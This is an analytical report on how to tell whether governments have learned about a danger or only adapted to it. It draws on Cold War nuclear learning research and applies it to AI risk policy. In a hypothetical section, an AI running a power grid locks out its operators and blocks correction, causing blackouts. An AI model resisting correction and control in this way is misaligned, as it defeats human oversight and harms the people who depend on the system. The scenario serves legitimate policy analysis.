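# How to tell whether a government has learned about a danger or only adapted to it, with AI risk as the test

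## Why a change of policy does not prove a change of mind

Political scientists say that a government has learned about a danger when experience changes what its leaders or officials believe. They usually call it adaptation when only the government's words or policies change. Much of the research is about whether Washington and Moscow came to understand nuclear weapons differently during the Cold War or simply adjusted to each other's strength. The same question arises about artificial intelligence (AI), now that governments make speeches about its dangers and set up offices to deal with them.

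For example, on September 14, 2026, US President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force named after AI far more capable than people. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News (2026) in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

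Somebody may have changed the president's mind in those twenty days. But the companies may also have asked for something that the White House found useful to grant. And the remark and the task force may not conflict, since a president who thinks human extinction is a fantasy can still want an office that keeps American AI ahead of China's.

### Five readings of one change

Even when a policy really has changed, the government may have adopted new words only as cover, telling an audience what it wants to hear while carrying on as before. Expert advice can serve the same purpose. In *Learning and foreign policy*, a review of research on whether leaders learn from history, the political scientist Jack Levy (1994) points out that when experts disagree, politicians can pick those who already share their view and use them to justify it. Cover is hard to tell from conviction even decades later.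 Harry Truman invoked the lessons of Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938, to explain American policy in Korea. The political scientist Jack Snyder thought he did so to justify the policy, but Levy thinks Truman had genuinely learned from Munich.

A government may also actually change its conduct without changing its beliefs. Levy calls this structural adjustment, a response to changed incentives or constraints that requires no change in beliefs about how the world works. A commuter who takes the bus after petrol prices rise has not revised any opinion about cars. A state that builds more missiles because its neighbour has built a defence against them need not have revised any opinion about nuclear war. Cover and structural adjustment both count here as tactical adaptation, which means a change in policy or language that serves the same goals and rests on the same understanding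 of the danger as before.

Policy can also change through turnover, when people with different beliefs take office but nobody changes their mind. For example, a new head teacher who has always disliked phones bans them from the school. The organisation theorists James March and Johan Olsen, whose classification Levy borrows, list turnover among six ways in which organisations change, along with bargaining and imitation. Trump was president in both September and October, so turnover at the top cannot explain the American sequence, though a change of advisers might.

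The remaining readings are kinds of learning. Levy defines learning as a change in beliefs, in confidence in them, or in skills and procedures, that comes from observing and interpreting experience. Bar-Siman-Tov's *Adaptation and Learning in Conflict Management, Reduction, and Resolution* and Khan and Jacobs's *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia* (2014) later adopted this definition. The interpretation matters, since Levy places purely statistical updating closer to structural adjustment than to learning. When a person revises a probability by the rules of statistics as each piece of news arrives, the estimate follows directly from the news, so the person's own way of thinking explains nothing extra.

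In simple learning, new information changes the means a government uses but not its goals. Joseph Nye's *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987) gives a small example. The US Air Force decided that it might be safe enough to keep its rail-mobile missiles in garrison after it saw the Soviet Union do so with the new SS-24. The Air Force still wanted missiles that could survive an attack, but it had changed its view of how to get them.

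In complex learning, new information shows conflicts among means and goals, and the goals or priorities change. Ernst Haas's *When Knowledge Is Power* (1991), a study of how international organisations redefine their problems, borrows an example from the political scientist Karl Deutsch. A country installs an automated battery to shoot down incoming missiles. Its leaders then realise that the battery could set off a war nobody wants, so they subordinate it to a plan for keeping crises from escalating. If that proves too difficult, they may put preventing war altogether above the battery's original purpose.

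A government can learn and still get the answer wrong. Khan and Jacobs write that Pakistan's short-range nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, might count as correct simple learning if judged as an answer to a tactical puzzle. The weapons can count as incorrect learning for anyone concerned with stability between India and Pakistan, because they may prolong and sharpen a contest in which each side's defences frighten the other. A government that studied the evidence on AI for two years and sincerely concluded that the danger was smaller than it had feared would also have learned, whether or not it was right.

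A government can also change its mind without changing its policy. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan while Yuri Andropov led the Soviet Union from 1982 to 1984. Levy cites the political scientist Sarah Mendelson, who argues that Andropov had concluded from earlier failures that the troops had to leave, but thought a withdrawal politically infeasible. Bar-Siman-Tov, following Levy, divides the path from experience to policy into four steps. Leaders first draw a new belief from experience. They must then see that the belief calls for a different policy, overcome the obstacles to adopting it, and find the political support to carry it out. The process can stop at any point after the belief changes, and an outsider who watches only policy will then miss the change.

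### Where authors draw the line

The psychologist Philip Tetlock surveyed studies of foreign policy and distinguished five uses of "learning", some of them incompatible. A more recent review, *Learning in Political Analysis* (2023), still calls the concept difficult to define. "Adaptation" is the most confusing term, because some authors use it for what others call learning.

For Haas, an organisation adapts when it adds or drops activities without examining the theories behind its programmes, and learns when it questions both those theories and its original values. Most simple learning therefore counts as adaptation in Haas's scheme, along with many other changes. Bar-Siman-Tov quotes a related essay in which Haas says that decision makers who adopt new ends are still adapting if they leave their beliefs about cause and effect alone.

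In Haas's account, the World Bank's task was rebuilding Europe in 1945, promoting industrial growth in poor countries by 1955 and eliminating poverty by 1975. The bank learned if experts persuaded it to accept a new theory of development that connected the new purposes to the old. If it had only added new tasks to old ones, it would have adapted. By that standard, a ministry that adds "AI safety" to its list of duties may be adapting, however new the duty is.

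Khan and Jacobs worked with Indian, Pakistani and American experts on what India and Pakistan had learned since their nuclear tests of 1998. They found that scholars in the region also used "adaptation" for a change of means without a change of overarching goals. Bar-Siman-Tov instead treats adaptation, simple learning and complex learning as three stages on the way from war to peace. Levy uses "structural adjustment" instead of "adaptation" because evolutionary biology and cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems) equate adaptation with learned behaviour.

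In this report, learning means a change in beliefs, as it does for Levy. Nye divides learning into simple and complex, and both count as learning here. "Adaptation" appears without "tactical" only where it is another author's word.

This choice leaves simple learning and structural adjustment hard to tell apart in some cases. Khan and Jacobs regard Pakistan's plans to answer Indian missile defence with more missiles, decoys and multiple warheads as at best simple learning of an action-reaction kind. The plans could as easily be structural adjustment. To decide, one would have to know whether Pakistani planners came to believe something new about how to deter India or only redid an old calculation to include India's defences. One cannot tell from the plans alone, and many AI policies will be hard to classify for the same reason.

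### Who learns, and about what

Beliefs belong to people, so it is not obvious what it means for a government to have them. Haas treats "an international organization learns" as shorthand. In Haas's view, the learners are clusters of bureaucratic units, not single officials or whole governments. An official may draw a lesson that the unit never adopts, sometimes because the official never shares it. Levy reports Lloyd Etheredge's explanation that the US government failed to learn from the Bay of Pigs, the botched invasion of Cuba in 1961, partly because subordinates ran a personal risk if they told the truth.

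Organisational learning means that lessons drawn by individuals become part of an organisation's rules, routines and memory, and so remain after those people leave. Levitt and March (1988), in a review of the research, describe organisations as learning by encoding inferences from history into the routines that guide behaviour. Khan and Jacobs give standard operating procedures as one way that individual learning about nuclear weapons becomes institutional.

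"A government" can mean a country's leaders, its agencies, or the state as a whole. The leaders are the president or prime minister and the few people who decide with them. In China they include the top of the Communist Party, which directs the state. The agencies include ministries, armed forces, regulators and research institutes. The state as a whole consists of the leaders, the agencies, and the laws and routines that bind whoever holds office. Leaders and agencies can each learn without the other. For example, an agency can learn about a danger while the president calls it a hoax. So the claim that "the United States has learned" about AI is incomplete unless it specifies who in the United States has learned.

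AI risk here means the danger of large-scale harm from advanced AI through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Misuse would include an attacker using a model to help make a biological weapon. An accident might be the failure of a system that runs a power grid. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who can no longer correct or stop them. The definition excludes the danger that a rival will build better AI first. Governments worry about that a great deal, and some of what they do in the name of AI safety may be a response to it instead. An indicator is something outsiders can observe and use as evidence of what a government believes, such as a speech, doctrine, budget or institution. It is useful here only if it is evidence of concern about AI risk rather than about rivals, and the name "Super Intelligence Force" could reflect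 either concern.

### Why a rival needs to know

The comparison should cover the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and China. American and Chinese companies build the most capable models, and neither government is likely to hold its companies back for long unless it trusts the other to do the same. Britain is a useful contrast because its AI industry is smaller, so it would give up less by restraining it.

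Suppose Beijing offers to limit its largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, if Washington does the same. If Beijing is making the offer because it is short of advanced chips, this is structural adjustment, and the offer will probably lapse when the chips arrive. But if Beijing has concluded that nobody yet knows how to control the resulting models, it would still have that reason for the offer after it got more chips. American negotiators would want to know Beijing's reason, because an offer based on scarcity calls for a short agreement and close inspection, while one based on concern about control might support a longer agreement.

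Research on war gives this reasoning some support. Bar-Siman-Tov, whose main example is the Arab-Israeli conflict, describes rivals who accept limits on how they fight while still believing that only force will get them what they want. Such limits hold mostly because the two sides are about equal in power and each can punish violations. The rivals can slide back when the balance of power shifts, domestic politics changes, or leaders come to see their interests differently. Learning can also fail, and in the same account a failure of complex learning can set the parties back further than tactical adaptation. Learned restraint may last longer than adapted restraint, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

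A rival would also be unwise to wait for complex learning, because it is rare and lesser changes can still be valuable. Haas expects learning to be far less common than adaptation, and counts most simple learning as adaptation, so the rare kind is the rethinking of goals. Bar-Siman-Tov sees security regimes, the shared rules and mechanisms by which enemies manage their military relations, as the main product of simple learning. These regimes can prevent war between states whose goals remain incompatible, and living under them sometimes leads both sides to rethink those goals.

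Sincere learning does not always produce restraint. India and Pakistan mobilised against each other in 2001 and 2002 without going to war, and Khan and Jacobs find that each drew a different and exaggerated lesson. India concluded that a long mobilisation could force changes in Pakistani policy, which eventually led to Cold Start, a plan for rapid, limited attacks. Pakistan concluded that its own mobilisation and its nuclear weapons had deterred India. Both governments had learned, and both became more confident in their own threats. A rival therefore needs to find out both whether the other government's beliefs have changed and what it now believes.

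A government has to judge from the outside whether another government has changed its mind. Bar-Siman-Tov warns that one side's learning may even prevent the other from learning if the other fails to recognise it, so each must show by declarations or actions that its change is sincere and not a bid for support at home or abroad. Declarations are easier, but a government that has adopted new words as cover will make them too.

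## Nye's simple and complex learning

In 1987 Joseph Nye asked what the American and Soviet governments had learned from living with nuclear weapons. He divided learning into simple and complex, and much of the later work on nuclear learning uses this division, including Khan and Jacobs's study of India and Pakistan.

At the time, most scholars explained US–Soviet relations with Realist theory, in which states respond to the distribution of power among them. Liberal theorists had developed two other ideas, learning and regimes, but had applied them mainly to the world economy. A regime in this sense is a set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states follow in some area. Nye thought each school could add to the other. He argued that no overall regime governed the superpowers' security relations, but that regimes did constrain parts of them. He wanted to know how learning had helped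 build those regimes and how the regimes had affected learning.

### Means, goals and interests

In simple learning, a government changes only the means it uses to pursue its goals. In complex learning, it recognises that its means and goals conflict in a situation with complex causes, and it settles on new priorities and trade-offs. It can do this without giving up any goal, since ranking two old goals in a new order is enough.

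The definitions assume a chain in which most goals are also means to something larger. A government wants missiles to deter an attack, and it wants to deter an attack to keep its people alive. Suppose it gives up defending its cities against missiles because it now thinks these defences provoke the other side. Its goal has changed if the goal was to defend the cities, but only its means have changed if the goal was to keep people alive. Two analysts who agree on all the facts can therefore classify the case differently, depending on which step in the chain they treat as the goal.

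Nye's larger claim is about national interests, which Realists usually derive from a state's position and power. Nye (2011) restated it in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, arguing that learning occurs internationally when new knowledge gradually redefines what a state takes its interests to be and so leads to new policies. For example, an American official in 1950 might have welcomed any sign of disorder in the Soviet armed forces. Once the same official understood that an accidental Soviet launch could destroy Chicago, good order in Soviet missile units became an American interest. However, the article also counts adjustment to a changed situation as one way governments redefine their interests, and Levy would classify some of that as structural adjustment.

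### The five nuclear areas

Nye found that the superpowers had learned more about some nuclear matters than others. He compared five: how destructive the weapons are, how to keep control of them, how to stop their spread, how to stabilize the arms race and how to structure deterrent forces. His 2011 article revisited much of the same history to draw lessons for computer security.

Goals changed most clearly in response to the destructive power of nuclear weapons. Planners at first assumed that atomic bombs would stay scarce. The hydrogen bomb ended that assumption in the early 1950s, and weapons tests and modelling gradually showed both governments what a war would do. Nye quotes Nikita Khrushchev, who recalled that when he became Soviet leader and learned the facts, he could not sleep for several days. He was able to sleep again once he became convinced that "we could never possibly use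 these weapons", though he added that the country must still be prepared. Khan and Jacobs would call Khrushchev's discovery of the facts factual learning, and his conclusion that the weapons could never be used inferential learning.

In practice, the superpowers then followed unwritten rules. They did not fight each other directly, did not use nuclear weapons and kept talking during crises. They also came to respect each other's spheres of influence in Europe. Their joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" came only in 1985, from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. This fits the definition of complex learning, because both governments went on competing but put avoiding war with each other above winning.

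This learning may not have gone deep. Khrushchev had apparently learned that nuclear weapons were unusable without concluding that threats were useless too. He still issued an ultimatum over Berlin in 1958, which *Back from the Brink* (Weil 2011), an undergraduate thesis on his foreign policy, treats as plain coercion. Soviet officers also disagreed with one another. Nye notes that in 1965 General Talenskii called it a dangerous illusion that nuclear war could still serve politics, while Lieutenant Colonel Rybkin warned that ruling out victory would disarm the army morally. Nye also cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who suspected that Washington's restraint owed more to moral scruple and public relations than to fear of escalation. If Gaddis was right, part of that restraint had little to do with any new belief about how a war would spread.

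Control problems are the ways a war might start without anybody deciding to start one. As false alarms and accidents accumulated, both governments came to see them as a danger in their own right, so they set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow and, in the early 1970s, held talks on nuclear accidents and on incidents between their navies at sea. Most of this looks like simple learning, since neither government had wanted an accidental war and the new arrangements were better tools for avoiding one. But a force that can fire within minutes is harder to keep safe. A government that accepts a slower response in exchange for fewer accidents has made the kind of trade-off that Nye's definition of complex learning requires.

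The United States' first theory about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, failed. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries help with nuclear energy. Nye explained in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987) that Washington hoped the recipients would keep to peaceful uses and that its exports would give it some leverage over them. The exports also created a lobby for nuclear energy at home and abroad, which by Nye's account helped India get the materials for its 1974 nuclear explosion.

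Both superpowers gradually stopped trusting that the nuclear technology they shared would stay peaceful. They began to cooperate in the mid-1960s, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Two countries with huge arsenals always gain by keeping everyone else out, as a Realist would point out, but they had the same interest in the 1950s, when Washington was promoting nuclear exports. That interest cannot by itself explain why the policy changed, which is a point in favour of learning. The learning was at least partly complex, because Washington had found a conflict between spreading nuclear energy and containing nuclear weapons. It was also incomplete, as the nuclear industry and its allies in Congress fought back when the Carter administration tried in 1977 to slow the use of plutonium as a fuel.

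Arms race stability depends on whether each side's new weapons give the other a reason to build more. Both governments came to see the race as volatile, costly and risky. According to Miller's *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order*, McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, said in 1969 that the time had come to limit an "extravagant contest". The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced agreements in the 1970s, but in Nye's judgement these did little to control numbers, and the procedures for checking compliance sometimes led to disputes of their own. Not everyone in Washington accepted the new belief. In 1976 the former official Paul Nitze and the Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group, warned of American weakness when the country had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. Two governments that wanted to spend less could also have signed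 the same agreements without changing their view of the race, so this area gives weaker evidence of learning than proliferation does.

The superpowers learned least about the structure of their deterrent forces, that is, which weapons to build and what to aim them at. The strategist Bernard Brodie and his colleagues had argued in 1946 that having more bombs would not bring superiority and that a country needed only a force able to survive an attack and retaliate. France and China still base their strategies on that idea. The United States and the Soviet Union moved away from it once the hydrogen bomb made small, powerful warheads possible and missiles cut the warning time to less than an hour.

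Nuclear strategists then ran into what Nye calls the usability paradox. Weapons that nobody could use would not deter anybody, so strategists kept looking for ways to make the weapons seem usable, such as plans to strike the enemy's own missiles. No one could test these plans. When a general challenged Alain Enthoven, a young civilian analyst at the Pentagon, over war plans, Enthoven answered that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general.

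Most of what the two sides learned here was simple, like the US Air Force's lesson from Soviet missile trains. SALT limited some forces without settling what they were for. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Nye said the basic problem had not changed much since he wrote about it in the 1980s. A greater prospect that nuclear weapons will be used makes a threat more credible, but it also makes a disaster more likely.

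### Why agreements came late

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, an early scheme for the international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union dismissed it as a ploy to preserve the American monopoly. According to Nye, each side learned alone over the following years, and their beliefs grew alike more than two decades before formal cooperation began. That figure is slightly too high, because the two governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, eighteen years after Hiroshima, but it fits better for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT.

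Nye thinks the order of the agreements mattered. The test ban came first because other countries could easily detect a test in the atmosphere and because people could see the ban largely as an environmental measure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained third countries, while limits on the superpowers' own arsenals had to wait until the 1970s. So the lack of a treaty between Washington and Beijing on advanced AI would be poor evidence that neither government had learned anything about the danger. They might already agree about the danger but still distrust each other or be unable to check compliance.

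Learning also tends to happen in bursts. Nye argues that large organisations often learn from crises because one dramatic event gives people a way to organise many scattered experiences. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close to war, and both drew lessons about cooperation from it. Kennedy soon gave the speech at American University that prepared the way for the test ban talks. Khan and Jacobs describe a similar pattern in South Asia, where India and Pakistan learned from brinkmanship only after each crisis was over. Some of the experts they worked with thought the crises had come too close together for either government to learn properly.

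Governments can learn without a crisis. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Players who expect to meet many more times can learn that cooperating is better for them. Nye thinks early agreements between the superpowers encouraged later ones in this way, and that informal meetings helped, such as the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides talked.

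Different parts of a government also learn at different speeds. American civilians found out in 1957 that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, had a private policy for starting a war. Early in the SALT talks, Soviet military leaders complained that the Americans discussed secret military information in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. The Americans' openness widened the discussion inside the Soviet government, and in Nye's account the talks helped to produce a more sophisticated generation of Soviet officers. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko seems to have hoped for this, since he thought contact with the Americans would make Soviet soldiers more than "martinets".

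So even a leader who has learned may need help to change the state. According to Khan and Jacobs, the political scientist Peter Lavoy holds that complex learning requires leaders who challenge basic assumptions and an organisation that preserves the lessons and rewards people for questioning its goals.

### Other ladders of learning

Several scholars have ranked learning or policy change by depth, but their levels do not quite match. Zaki complains in *Policy Learning* that decades of research have produced many overlapping constructs, which people often lump together as "learning types".

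Nye refers readers to the organisation theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, whose *Organizational Learning* (1978) distinguishes single-loop from double-loop learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects an error without questioning its norms and objectives, much as a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. In double-loop learning, members of the organisation question the norms or objectives themselves, as a householder might ask whether the room needs to be so warm. The norms they question need not be ultimate goals, so double-loop learning covers somewhat more than Nye's complex learning.

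Philip Tetlock divided policymakers' beliefs into three levels, with tactical beliefs at the bottom, beliefs about strategy in the middle, and basic assumptions and goals at the top. He expected people to revise the lower levels first and to question their goals only after their strategies had failed repeatedly. Nye's two categories have no middle level, so a change of strategy usually counts as simple learning, just as the smallest change of tactics does.

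Peter Hall's *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (1993) distinguishes three orders of change in British economic policy. In a first-order change, a government alters the setting of an existing instrument, such as an interest rate. In a second-order change, it adopts a new instrument for the same goals. In a third-order change, it also changes the ranking of its goals and its general picture of how the economy works, which Hall calls a paradigm. His example is the British move from Keynesian policy, which put employment first, to monetarism, which put inflation first. Margaret Thatcher's election in 1979 was central to that move, so a third-order change can come largely from turnover in office.

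In *Changing Course*, the political scientist Charles Hermann (1990) ranks changes in foreign policy itself. In an adjustment change, a government alters only its level of effort or the range of its targets. A programme change brings in new methods, a goal change replaces or abandons the purpose, and an orientation change alters a country's whole approach to world affairs. In Vietnam, the United States made an adjustment change when it sent more military aid around 1960 and a programme change when it sent combat troops in 1965. It made a goal change when it decided to accept that South Vietnam might fall rather than send the troops back. Hermann doubts whether the caution that followed amounted to an orientation change, and he admits that the levels are sometimes hard to tell apart.

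### A model incident, level by level

Suppose an AI system that helps run a national power grid locks out its human operators. For a day it blocks every attempt to correct it, and two regions lose electricity. Before the incident, the government wanted its companies to lead the world in AI and the public to be safe, and it assumed voluntary testing would serve both aims.

The mildest response would be to test more. The government might hire more testers and ask companies to give them six weeks with each new model instead of two. It would be treating the blackout as a fault that better testing could have caught.

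The government might instead conclude that voluntary testing cannot work, because a company in a hurry will skip it. It could then require a licence before any company connects a model to the grid. This is a much bigger step, and companies would probably resist it. But if ministers still want their companies to lead and think licences make leading safer, the licence requirement falls in the same category as the extra testers under Nye's scheme.

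Complex learning would begin when ministers noticed that their two aims conflict. They might decide that the hurry to lead helped cause the blackout, since it pushed companies to release systems that nobody yet knew how to control. If they then ranked control above leadership, they would accept that a rival might release a stronger model first. They might even start to treat the rival as a partner in controlling AI, which would affect trade, intelligence and military planning.

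| Response to the blackout | Nye | Argyris and Schön | Tetlock | Hall | Hermann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More testers and longer tests | Simple | Single-loop | Tactics | First order | Adjustment |
| A licence before use on the grid | Simple | Double-loop if officials question the norm that companies decide | Strategy | Second order | Programme |
| Control ranked above leadership | Complex | Double-loop | Goals | Third order | Goal |
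| The rival treated as a partner across many policies | Complex | Double-loop | Goals | Third order | Orientation |

The schemes differ most in how they classify the licence. This is a problem for AI policy because much of what governments argue about, such as who must test a model and who may stop its release, falls in this middle range between Nye's two categories. An observer using only those categories would miss the difference between a government that hired twenty testers and one that took the decision about release away from the companies.

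### The problem of observing goals

Using the table requires knowing what ministers were thinking, but outsiders see the licence and have to guess how ministers ranked the goals behind it. Nye's account of the Cold War has the same difficulty. If an analyst infers from Khrushchev's signing of the test ban that he had put arms control above confrontation, it would be circular to use that new priority to explain why he signed.

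Hermann has this problem with goal changes, because one of the signs he looks for is policy that contradicts the old goal. That is fine for classifying policies, which is all he was attempting. The reasoning becomes circular when someone takes the classification as proof that beliefs changed and then cites the changed beliefs as the cause of the policy.

Weil tries to avoid this circle. Nobody can observe beliefs, so he first measures whether Khrushchev's negotiating posture in each year from 1955 to 1963 was coercive or accommodating. He warns that a change in posture may reflect adaptation instead of learning. He then uses memoirs and Soviet records to test learning against other explanations, namely the nuclear balance, the Soviet quarrel with China and pressures at home. He concludes that the Cuban missile crisis led Khrushchev to reconsider his beliefs.

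Weil compares beliefs to quarks, which physicists detect only by their effects. The comparison makes beliefs look easier to infer than they are. Physicists accept quarks because rival theories fail to account for what they measure, but a Soviet leader whose country was weaker than the United States and at odds with China had reasons to sign a test ban even if his beliefs had not changed.

Besides the agreements, Nye had some evidence from conversations with Soviet academicians in Moscow in 1984 and 1986, with people at Offutt Air Force Base, the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces, and with officials in Washington. Such conversations can reveal reasoning that a treaty does not, but a Soviet academician speaking to an American visitor had reason to make his government sound thoughtful.

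## Levy's critique of explanations by learning

By the early 1990s political scientists were using learning to explain arms control, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the end of the Cold War. Jack Levy thought many of them overstated its influence. When a government failed and then changed its policy, they concluded that it had learned from the failure, although it may have had other reasons to change. In his 1994 review, where he calls the subject a "conceptual minefield", Levy sets a low standard for saying that somebody has learned but a high one for saying that learning changed a policy.

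### What counts as learning

Learning in Levy's sense starts from experience, which people can go looking for. Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote about hazardous technologies, favoured small-scale trial and error, and the management scholar Sim Sitkin advised organisations to seek out small losses and learn from them. Levy thinks this advice suits managers better than statesmen, who can hardly fight a small war as an experiment.

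Levy distinguishes causal from diagnostic learning. In causal learning, people change their beliefs about cause and effect, such as whether concessions to an aggressor invite further demands. In diagnostic learning, they change their beliefs about a particular situation or opponent, such as what this aggressor wants and how strong he is.

In March 1939 Germany occupied Prague, breaking the promises Hitler had made at Munich six months earlier. If Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had concluded that Hitler was a liar but still thought that concessions work with leaders who keep their word, his learning would have been diagnostic. Many politicians later drew a causal lesson from the same events, that concessions to dictators always make them bolder. A causal lesson can apply to many more cases than a diagnosis. A conclusion about Hitler had no bearing on Egypt in 1956, but a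 rule about dictators did, and Anthony Eden invoked Munich when he sent British troops to Suez. Levy allows that a causal lesson can also be narrow, covering only certain kinds of states or certain periods.

Some scholars count a change of belief as learning only if the new belief is more accurate or makes policy more effective. Levy rejects this condition. An analyst who applied it would have to know the right answer, and in foreign policy people dispute the right answer for decades. Lebow and Zhang (2024), in *History, Learning, and International Relations*, give the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. President George W. Bush proclaimed success soon after Saddam Hussein fell, and most observers now regard the war as a disaster. But in a poll they cite, 43 per cent of Americans still thought the decision to use force was right, against almost 48 per cent who thought it wrong.

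Levy also wants to explain why policies change, and wrong lessons change them as much as right ones do. Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) argued that Europe's leaders took the risks that led to war in 1914 because they did not foresee how long and costly the war would be and did not know their own armies' plans. Lebow and Zhang say historians have since rejected this argument, but the book impressed President Kennedy and may have made him more cautious in the Cuban missile crisis. The French, by contrast, concluded correctly that defenders had held a decisive advantage on the Western Front in the First World War, and they built the Maginot Line on that basis. Tanks, infantry and aircraft working together then made the lesson obsolete. If learning had to be accurate, an analyst could not count Tuchman's influence on Kennedy as learning.

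A drawback of Levy's definition is that a government counts as having learned even if what it now believes is wrong. In ordinary speech, nobody says that a child has "learned" that seven eights are fifty-four. People who study learning because they want fewer wars also care a great deal about which lessons governments draw, and under Levy's definition they have to judge separately whether those lessons are right.

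Other scholars say that people have learned when their thinking draws more distinctions and connects them better. Levy objects that researchers need a great deal of time and data to measure this, and that experience can also make a person's view simpler. He cites Jerel Rosati's study of the Carter administration, which came to office in 1977 seeing a world of many actors and many problems, from human rights to energy. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the administration saw mostly a contest with Moscow. Carter said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else the Soviets had done since he took office.

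People can also start to think in more complex ways without any new experience. In a 1983 experiment that Levy cites, Philip Tetlock found that people thought in more complex ways when they expected to justify their views to someone whose opinions they did not know. So a minister who gives a parliamentary committee a subtler answer than last year may have expected harder questions rather than learned anything new about the danger.

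### From one official's lesson to a government's policy

Because individuals do the learning, Levy needs to explain how their lessons reach policy. He starts from a cycle that James March and Johan Olsen described. Experience changes what an official believes, and the official tries to change the organisation's routines. If the official succeeds, the organisation acts differently, and the results give its members new experience to interpret.

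Routines here include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, along with the culture through which members make sense of them. Levy puts more weight on this step than Ernst Haas does. For Levy, if every engineer in a ministry knows that a valve sticks but the inspection manual still doesn't mention it, only the engineers have learned, not the ministry.

The cycle often breaks at the start, because people don't want to report failures. The officials who kept quiet about the Bay of Pigs were protecting themselves. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear accidents and false alarms that Levy cites, describes a more respectable way to avoid bad news. When a bomber crashed with nuclear weapons on board and none of them produced a nuclear explosion, a commander could call this proof that the safeguards worked, and the commander's career depended on that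 reading. The same facts also supported a critic's view that the country had been lucky.

An official may also learn a lesson but lack the power to act on it, as Andropov did over Afghanistan. Levy points to July 1914 as another case. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had hoped that Britain would stay out of a European war. On 29 July the British foreign secretary warned the German ambassador that it probably would not. That night Bethmann Hollweg urged Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, to stop its army at Belgrade and negotiate. But Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia, and the next day Russia ordered general mobilisation. By 1 August Germany was at war. Bethmann Hollweg had learned about Britain's position too late, and he could not control his ally or his generals.

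Even a powerful official usually needs a coalition to change policy. Officials who live through the same failure may draw different lessons from it, and Levy cites James Clay Moltz, who connects the failure of Soviet economic reform to such divergent learning. Coalition partners may also have learned nothing. A finance minister, for example, can support leaving a war simply to save money. The resulting policy is then partly the work of people who wanted it anyway, and an outsider who sees only the policy cannot tell how much learning contributed to it.

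Early work on expert communities, including Haas's, mostly described knowledge flowing from specialists up to politicians. Levy prefers later studies, such as Janice Gross Stein's on Gorbachev, in which leaders also seek out experts.

### How policy changes without learning

Levy's central claim is that learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change. The cases of Andropov and Bethmann Hollweg show why it is not sufficient. It is not necessary because policy can change in several other ways, which a scholar who wants to credit learning has to address.

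Turnover is the easiest to see. Empress Elizabeth of Russia died in January 1762, during the Seven Years' War, when her armies and their allies had nearly defeated Prussia. Her successor, Peter III, admired the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, and made peace with him within months. Russia reversed its policy completely without anyone in St Petersburg having to change their mind.

Most cases of turnover are harder to separate from learning, because voters or party colleagues may choose a new leader after learning that the old policy failed. Scholars sometimes attribute a policy change to a new generation with its own formative experiences. Levy asks them to show that the generation shares the beliefs in question and that these beliefs, rather than something else, shaped the new policy.

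Selection works on a whole population. The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited scholars to submit computer programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. If the programs with high scores multiply and the others die out, the surviving population may become more cooperative even though no program has altered its rule. Levy notes that Axelrod's second tournament was different, because some entrants had learned from the results of the first and wrote new programs in response.

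States seldom die, so selection among them is slow, but Levy points out that regimes and leaders fall much more often. Something like selection can also happen inside a government. In a model by Andrew Farkas that Levy discusses, advisers gain influence when events favour policies close to the ones they wanted, and lose it when events do not. Policy can then improve after every failure without any adviser changing his or her beliefs, and from outside the government would appear to be learning very well.

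Structural adjustment is harder to separate from learning, as Pakistan's missile plans showed, because even a government that only adjusts must first notice what has changed. Noticing a neighbour's new weapons changes its beliefs about the neighbour's strength, which is diagnostic learning by Levy's definition. Levy sees the overlap and suggests calling the mixed cases "adaptive learning", but the new term doesn't help an analyst separate adjustment from learning. Learning is clearest when beliefs about cause and effect change too. A government that notices a new threat but responds by its old rules has learned about the threat but not about how to deal with it.

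Leaders can also choose a policy first and find the lesson afterwards. Lebow and Zhang describe how American supporters of military intervention, facing growing opposition at home, promoted lessons such as "staying the course". To support these lessons, the interventionists rewrote the history of Vietnam, presenting it as a war that the United States could have won.

David Robertson argued that politicians use lessons as weapons most where facts are contested and partisan differences are sharp. Levy predicts from this that leaders will use history to justify themselves more often in security policy than in foreign economic policy. If he is right, a historical analogy deserves more suspicion in a speech about war than in one about tariffs. Speeches about AI also warrant care, because even specialists disagree about the facts.

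A lesson may spread for reasons that have little to do with its truth. Lebow and Zhang propose that lessons spread when they are simple, flatter the country that draws them and call for action. The lesson of Munich reduces the choice to appeasement or resistance. The lesson of the Korean War was one of restraint, that the United States should avoid costly land wars in Asia. General Matthew Ridgway, who had commanded American forces in Korea, used it to argue against intervening in Vietnam, but it never influenced American policy as much as the lesson of Munich did.

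### Did Truman believe in Munich?

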